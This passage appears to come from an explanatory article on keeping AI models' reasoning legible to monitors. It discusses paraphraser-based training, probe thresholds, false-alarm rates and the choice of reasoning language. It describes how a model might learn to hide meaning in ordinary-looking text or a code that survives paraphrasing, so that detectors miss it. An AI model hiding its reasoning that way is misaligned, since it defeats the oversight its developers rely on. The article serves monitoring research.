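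A developer could instead train the model to write legibly. DeepSeek did a simple version of this by rewarding its model for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Schulz describes using a separate, frozen model during training to paraphrase the reasoning before the main model continues from it. If the paraphraser can't interpret the text, the paraphrase loses content and the main model does worse, so training favours wording that the paraphraser can interpret.

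Legibility training has two advantages over rewriting finished text. The model's own activations come from familiar wording, so the usual probe can work on them directly. Strange text also becomes a more useful warning. If the training cut the share of harmless traces that look unusual from 1% to 0.1%, the detector in the earlier example would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

But unlike rewriting a copy afterwards, training can change how the model writes its reasoning. Schulz warns that a model trained to avoid incomprehensible text might learn to hide meaning in ordinary-looking text, which a detector of strange wording would miss. With enough training, it might also learn a code that survives paraphrasing. A reward for consistent language should be less risky than a penalty for mentioning misbehaviour, because it doesn't depend on what the model reveals, but it still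 carries some risk.

Schulz suggests using the paraphraser only after training. If the model performs just as well when it has to continue from paraphrased reasoning, it probably doesn't depend on a code in the exact wording. Keeping the paraphraser out of training avoids teaching the model to get a code past it, but also removes the pressure to write legibly.

The developer also has to decide which language counts as legible. Under Google's rules, a model answering a Swahili prompt should reason in Swahili so that the user can follow it, but a probe trained in English would work better if the model reasoned in English. If the developer chooses Swahili, the probe needs separate tests and a separate threshold for Swahili.
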